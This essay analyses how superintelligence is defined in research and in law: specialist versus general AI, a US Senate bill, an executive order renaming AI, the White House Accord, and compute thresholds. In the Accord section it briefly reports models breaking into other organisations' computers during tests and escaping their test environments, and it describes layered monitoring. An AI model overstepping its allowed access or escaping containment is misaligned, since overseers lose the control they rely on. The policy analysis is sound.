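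Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people only seem general to themselves. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever but plays poorly by a computer's standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are extremely general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

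Their main technical argument is the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does well on some problems only by making assumptions that fail on others. They add that a system with fixed resources can learn one task better than many, and that training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at each. They conclude that one AI system should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry.

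The theorem rules out a system that is best at everything imaginable, but few people who want AGI mean that. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, such as a reliance on language, arithmetic, and cause and effect. Suppose that mastering one field takes 100 units of training, of which 80 are useful in every other field. Ten specialists would need 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, while one system that learned all ten fields would need 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. If the fields had nothing in common, both approaches would need 1,000. Medicine and law have much more in common than protein folding and laundry, which share very little.

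### Can a system be an expert without being general?

AlphaFold shows that this is possible for some tasks. Aguirre reports that its training took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. But predicting a protein's shape is an unusually self-contained task.

Medicine is harder to separate from general knowledge. One patient in Microsoft's tests was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had secretly drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO's panel considered what poisons a patient might find in a hospital, which led to a question about hand sanitiser and the right diagnosis for $795. Coming up with that question takes medical knowledge, but also some idea of what is on a ward and what a person desperate for alcohol might do. Aguirre similarly argues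 that driving safely enough takes wide knowledge of the world, even though it sounds like a narrow task.

MAI-DxO is a general model with a specialised procedure around it, as WarpSpeed partly is. The best version scored 65.6 points more than the physicians in 2025, and o3 without the panel accounted for 58.7 of those points, or about nine-tenths. With o3, the panel mainly made diagnosis cheaper. It helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across the models tested. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, much of the improvement in the 2026 study also came from stronger underlying models, and the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

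Suleyman offers MAI-DxO as an example of a narrower kind of superintelligence, but this narrow product runs on a general model. Nori and colleagues see an advantage in being able to use any company's model, because a hospital can switch to a better one without rebuilding the system. That is good engineering, but it means that medical superintelligence, at least in this form, depends on somebody continuing to build better general models.

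Goldfeder and colleagues give a better answer by pointing out that some large models send each request to specialised groups of their own parameters, so a model that looks general may rely on specialised parts. This may be true, but it undermines the practical contrast between expert and general systems, since the developer still trains and sells one general model. Drexler has acknowledged that language models developed quite differently from anything he expected, though he thinks his account of how services fit together still holds.

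Aguirre's proposal withstands this objection best because it does not require experts to be narrow. It allows a system to be both general and highly intelligent if it is passive, so most of the safety depends on keeping it passive. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Neither would be easy to sell to customers who already use AI agents, and a model that plans poorly would probably be worse at a doctor's work.

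### Putting specialists together

A company that had expert systems in every field could connect them. *Definitions for Conditions*, a list of scenarios for the future of AI, describes one in which narrow systems merge into a single superintelligence. If that happened, a rule against building general systems would only have delayed their arrival.

Drexler intends this result. His services add up to general intelligence, but agents are only one kind of product the collection can supply, according to a passage Pablo (2022) quotes on the EA Forum. A collection of services can answer requests in every field without having a goal of its own. Goldfeder and colleagues also want developers to combine specialist systems, with engineers designing how the parts work together.

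Aguirre welcomes combinations too, if people can follow what passes between the parts. His limit on computation would cover them, because it counts the training of every network that contributes to an answer. Suppose a company trains 20 specialists with 10^26 operations each. An answer that draws on five of them would count as 5 × 10^26 operations and be legal, but one that draws on all 20 would count as 2 × 10^27 and break the limit. The count starts again wherever a person significantly changes what one system passes to the next, so companies would have a reason to keep people involved. They would also be tempted to hire someone to make token changes, and an inspector would have to judge which changes were significant.

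Suleyman says less about this. He expects specialised systems to pose less severe control problems, but a company whose companion could call on its medical and energy systems would have something close to a general assistant. His restrictions on autonomy would then matter more than separating the systems by field.

### Competition

A company that builds only expert systems may lose customers to one that builds general systems. The second company can sell the same system to every industry, and an owner who wants AI to run a business with little supervision has a reason to prefer one general agent to many specialized services that each wait for instructions.

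Suleyman acknowledges that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem and thinks that solving it will take coordination between companies and governments. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft was willing to give up some capability to keep humans in control. Without an outside rule, the company could reverse that decision whenever it thought it was giving up too much.

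Aguirre relies on outside rules for this reason. He thinks governments could enforce a cap because very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, and because those chips can include hardware that limits how their owners use them. He tells governments that fear falling behind a rival that the winner of a race to superintelligence would not control what it had built. That argument would persuade only leaders who share his view of the danger, since a leader who expects to keep control still has a strong reason to continue. Aguirre accepts that at least the United States and China would each have to decide for themselves not to build superintelligence.

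On Drexler's account, companies have less reason to race towards a general agent, because services could automate AI research without one. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that competition favours specialised AI, because customers drop systems that are too expensive or unreliable for the job. The success of products such as WarpSpeed is some evidence for this. But customers choose between finished products, and a specialised product can have a general model inside it. Competition could therefore fill the market with specialised products and still reward the companies that build the most capable general models.

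## Superintelligence in law and official language

Aguirre and Suleyman both look to governments for limits that a company couldn't drop when competition got harder. To write such limits into law, legislators have to define the systems they cover precisely enough for a court to apply the definition. Two US senators have proposed a legal definition of artificial superintelligence. President Trump has made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for AI of every kind. The European Union and California avoid both "superintelligence" and "AGI" and identify systems mainly by how much computation was used to train them.

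### The Senate bill

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, an artificial superintelligence is AI that has all three of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
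2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adapting.
3. It may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, with "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A system can therefore meet the second condition by matching humans, whereas Bostrom required performance far above the human level. An AGI that could also work alone for weeks and rewrite its own software would count as a superintelligence under the bill.

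The standard may even be lower than the one for AGI. If "most" means more than half, a system that matched people in 51 domains out of 100 could meet the second condition, though few researchers would call it general. The senators use the stronger phrase "virtually all domains" only elsewhere in the bill, to describe where AI is heading. They also don't specify which humans they mean. If they mean the median adult, a lawyer could argue that the best coding agents of late 2026 already qualify, but that argument would be much harder to make if they mean top experts.

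The third condition is a judgement about danger, which most other definitions leave out. Under this definition, a system that outperformed every human at everything would not be a superintelligence if its developers could prove it was controllable. The words about easy modification broaden the definition, so a company couldn't escape it just by selling its model as a chatbot that only answers questions, if a customer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon.

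The definition has little direct effect, because the bill would not ban superintelligence. It would require developers to submit "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who refused, or who released a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. Through the programme, the department would also watch for superintelligence, help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach it, and draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

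The bill was still in the Senate's commerce committee as of June 2026, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

Exactly a year after the senators introduced their bill, Trump signed an executive order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations the week before, then held a poll on social media. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

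The legal definition did not change. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI covers whatever an existing federal statute counts as AI, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by people. Chess programs and film recommendation software both meet that definition. "Super Intelligence" in this sense requires no minimum breadth or level of ability, and no comparison with human ability.

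The order's stated reason for the new name is closer to the older meaning. It says today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That may be true of the leading systems, but the new name also covers software such as spam filters.

Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the term already had an established technical meaning. Researchers and companies usually write "superintelligence" as one word, while the White House writes it as two capitalized words, which helps distinguish the meanings in print but not in speech. In the first week of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. As the executive branch uses the term, that would ban all AI, including the research the Department of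 Energy was funding when it announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science".

Agencies have adopted the name "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) found 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov site on 2 October. By the end of the month the site was called SI.gov and did not mention AI. Six of the twelve projects in the Department of Energy's announcement still had "AI" in their names, according to Giella. The order does not require agencies to rewrite old documents, but a White House fact sheet applied the new name retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies".

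Other parts of government have refused. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a language model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". Companies may find the same system called "SI" in a letter from a federal agency and "AI" in the contract, the state law and their own policies. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey advises them to manage both terms instead of changing every reference.

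The order also gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, until 28 November to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. If Congress replaced the old term with the new one, the Hawley-Blumenthal definition would become confusing, because "artificial superintelligence" would be a rare and dangerous kind of "Super Intelligence". If Congress instead reserved the new term for the most capable systems, agencies would have to stop using it for everything else.

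### The White House Accord

On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", the most advanced models of the day, although its title suggests machines that surpass humans. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

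The accord deals with problems that already exist, such as models breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models got outside their test environments. None of the four layers depends on whether a model is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, so the vague title does little harm for now. The title would matter more if Congress made the accord law and kept the wording, because a company could then argue that rules on "Super Intelligence" didn't apply to a model that still made elementary mistakes.

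### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group with which Aguirre is affiliated, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, were among the first to sign.

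The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a far higher standard than the Senate bill's. It excludes AGI and even a system that only equalled the best expert in every field. The definition doesn't require autonomy, so a system that only answered questions could qualify. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and Genewein and colleagues' comparison with tens of thousands of experts shows how much those readings differ.

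This statement is clear enough for a short public statement, which doesn't need the precision of a statute, but a government would have trouble enforcing it. Its definition describes what a finished system can do, while its prohibition applies to development. An inspector who visits a company halfway through a training run can't measure abilities that the model doesn't have yet. Enforcement would need some sign that is visible earlier, and legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation.

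### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest rules apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has the capabilities for this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

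A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could do it in a month.

The three texts count operations differently:

| Text | Threshold | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All work before release that is meant to improve the model, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning |
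| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Senate bill | 10^26 | Computing power used to train the system, with no list of stages |

The Senate bill is the least clear. It defines "computing power" as resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI, but its threshold applies only to what a system "was trained using", so everyday use probably doesn't count. It is harder to tell whether the threshold includes the computing power an older model used to write the training examples. The EU rules explicitly include it, while California's list doesn't mention it.

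These details became important on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026). According to backslashN, Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

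On that count, most of the year's Claude models would not be frontier models under California's law or advanced systems under the Senate bill. Many are probably above the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, but "less than 10^26" doesn't confirm it. Anthropic would still have duties in California if it had trained even one model above that state's threshold, and a reply to backslashN suggests that its largest models probably were. But the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones, however capable they were.

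Under the Senate bill, a company could build a system that met all three conditions for superintelligence with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the programme set up to watch for superintelligence would have no power to test it. The energy secretary could propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution that became law. backslashN sees a similar problem for international agreements, since some proposals would let researchers publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors were monitoring every data centre large enough to use them dangerously.

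The thresholds still have an advantage, because a developer can calculate the number before training starts and nobody has to decide what "most domains" means. They work best for choosing which models to examine, which is roughly how the EU uses them. A company can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25, and the European Commission can put a smaller model in the category because of its abilities or its number of users. Unusually, the law compares those abilities with those of the most advanced existing models instead of with people's, so the standard rises as AI improves.

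Kaplan was responding to a different idea, proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on a model's *loss*, with each company promising not to go beyond a given limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations.

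Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But developers measure it after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns later from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill in science and programming. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for several such drawbacks.

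### Rules based on named abilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry about countries racing to build it. But they think "AGI" is too vague to guide policy, and would rather directly name the abilities that matter, such as expert-level virology or hacking.

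They argue that because AI systems' abilities are uneven, there may never be a day when everyone agrees that AGI has arrived. A rule that waits for that day could come too late. A model that can guide someone through making a virus is also just as dangerous whether or not it can do accounts or drive a car.

A test published a month later supports them. The Virology Capabilities Test, created by researchers at SecureBio and several other organisations, consists of practical laboratory questions that are hard to answer by searching the internet. Virologists got about 22% right on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 got about 44%. Few people in April 2025 thought o3 was AGI, so a law that applied only to AGI would not have covered it.

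Such tests have limits. Answering a question about a failed experiment is not the same as doing the experiment, and the same knowledge helps people who make vaccines. Regulators can also list only the abilities they have thought of. The Senate bill's vague wording about open-ended environments and broad objectives at least covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

Some official texts already refer to specific abilities. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although it applies only to models above the compute threshold. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that relies on ability alone. Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The results determine which models count as frontier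 models under a voluntary scheme, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass or fail it. It also means companies can't tell whether a model counts as frontier, so they may ask the government during development.

"Frontier model" is becoming as hard to pin to one meaning as "superintelligence". California law uses it for a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the June order uses it for a model that scores high enough on a secret test.

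### An AI virologist under each text

Suppose a system trained with 10^24 operations surpasses every virologist at virology but can do nothing else. It would be a domain-specific superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it could be among the most dangerous systems in existence.

| Text | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Neither superintelligence nor "advanced" | One field is not "most domains", and it is below 10^26 |
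| September 2026 order | Super Intelligence | All AI is |
| June 2026 order | Probably not a frontier model | The test is for cyber abilities |
| Prohibition statement | Not superintelligence | It fails at nearly all other tasks |
| EU AI Act | Not a general-purpose model | It has one field |
| California's SB 53 | Not a frontier model | It is not general, and it is below 10^26 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A system that needs controls | It has a named dangerous ability |

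Only one government text classifies this system as superintelligent, and it would also classify a spam filter that way. The White House Accord is harder to apply because it lists biosecurity among the risks that companies should monitor only in frontier models, and people could disagree about whether a small specialist model is one.

If training instead took 2 × 10^26 operations, the developer would have to submit the system for testing under the Senate bill, which doesn't require an advanced system to be general. California's and the EU's rules for powerful models still wouldn't cover it, because both also require breadth. The EU law also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which might include an AI virologist.

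An earlier American order came closer to covering the virologist. In October 2023, President Biden required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold would have covered the virologist if it had been trained mostly on genomes, but not if it had been trained mostly on textbooks and laboratory notes. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

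The gap is smaller in practice than the table suggests, because the AI that beat the virologists in 2025 was a general model. Laws about general models can cover that kind of expertise without mentioning it. They would not cover it if a developer used a general model to train a small virology system and released only the small system.
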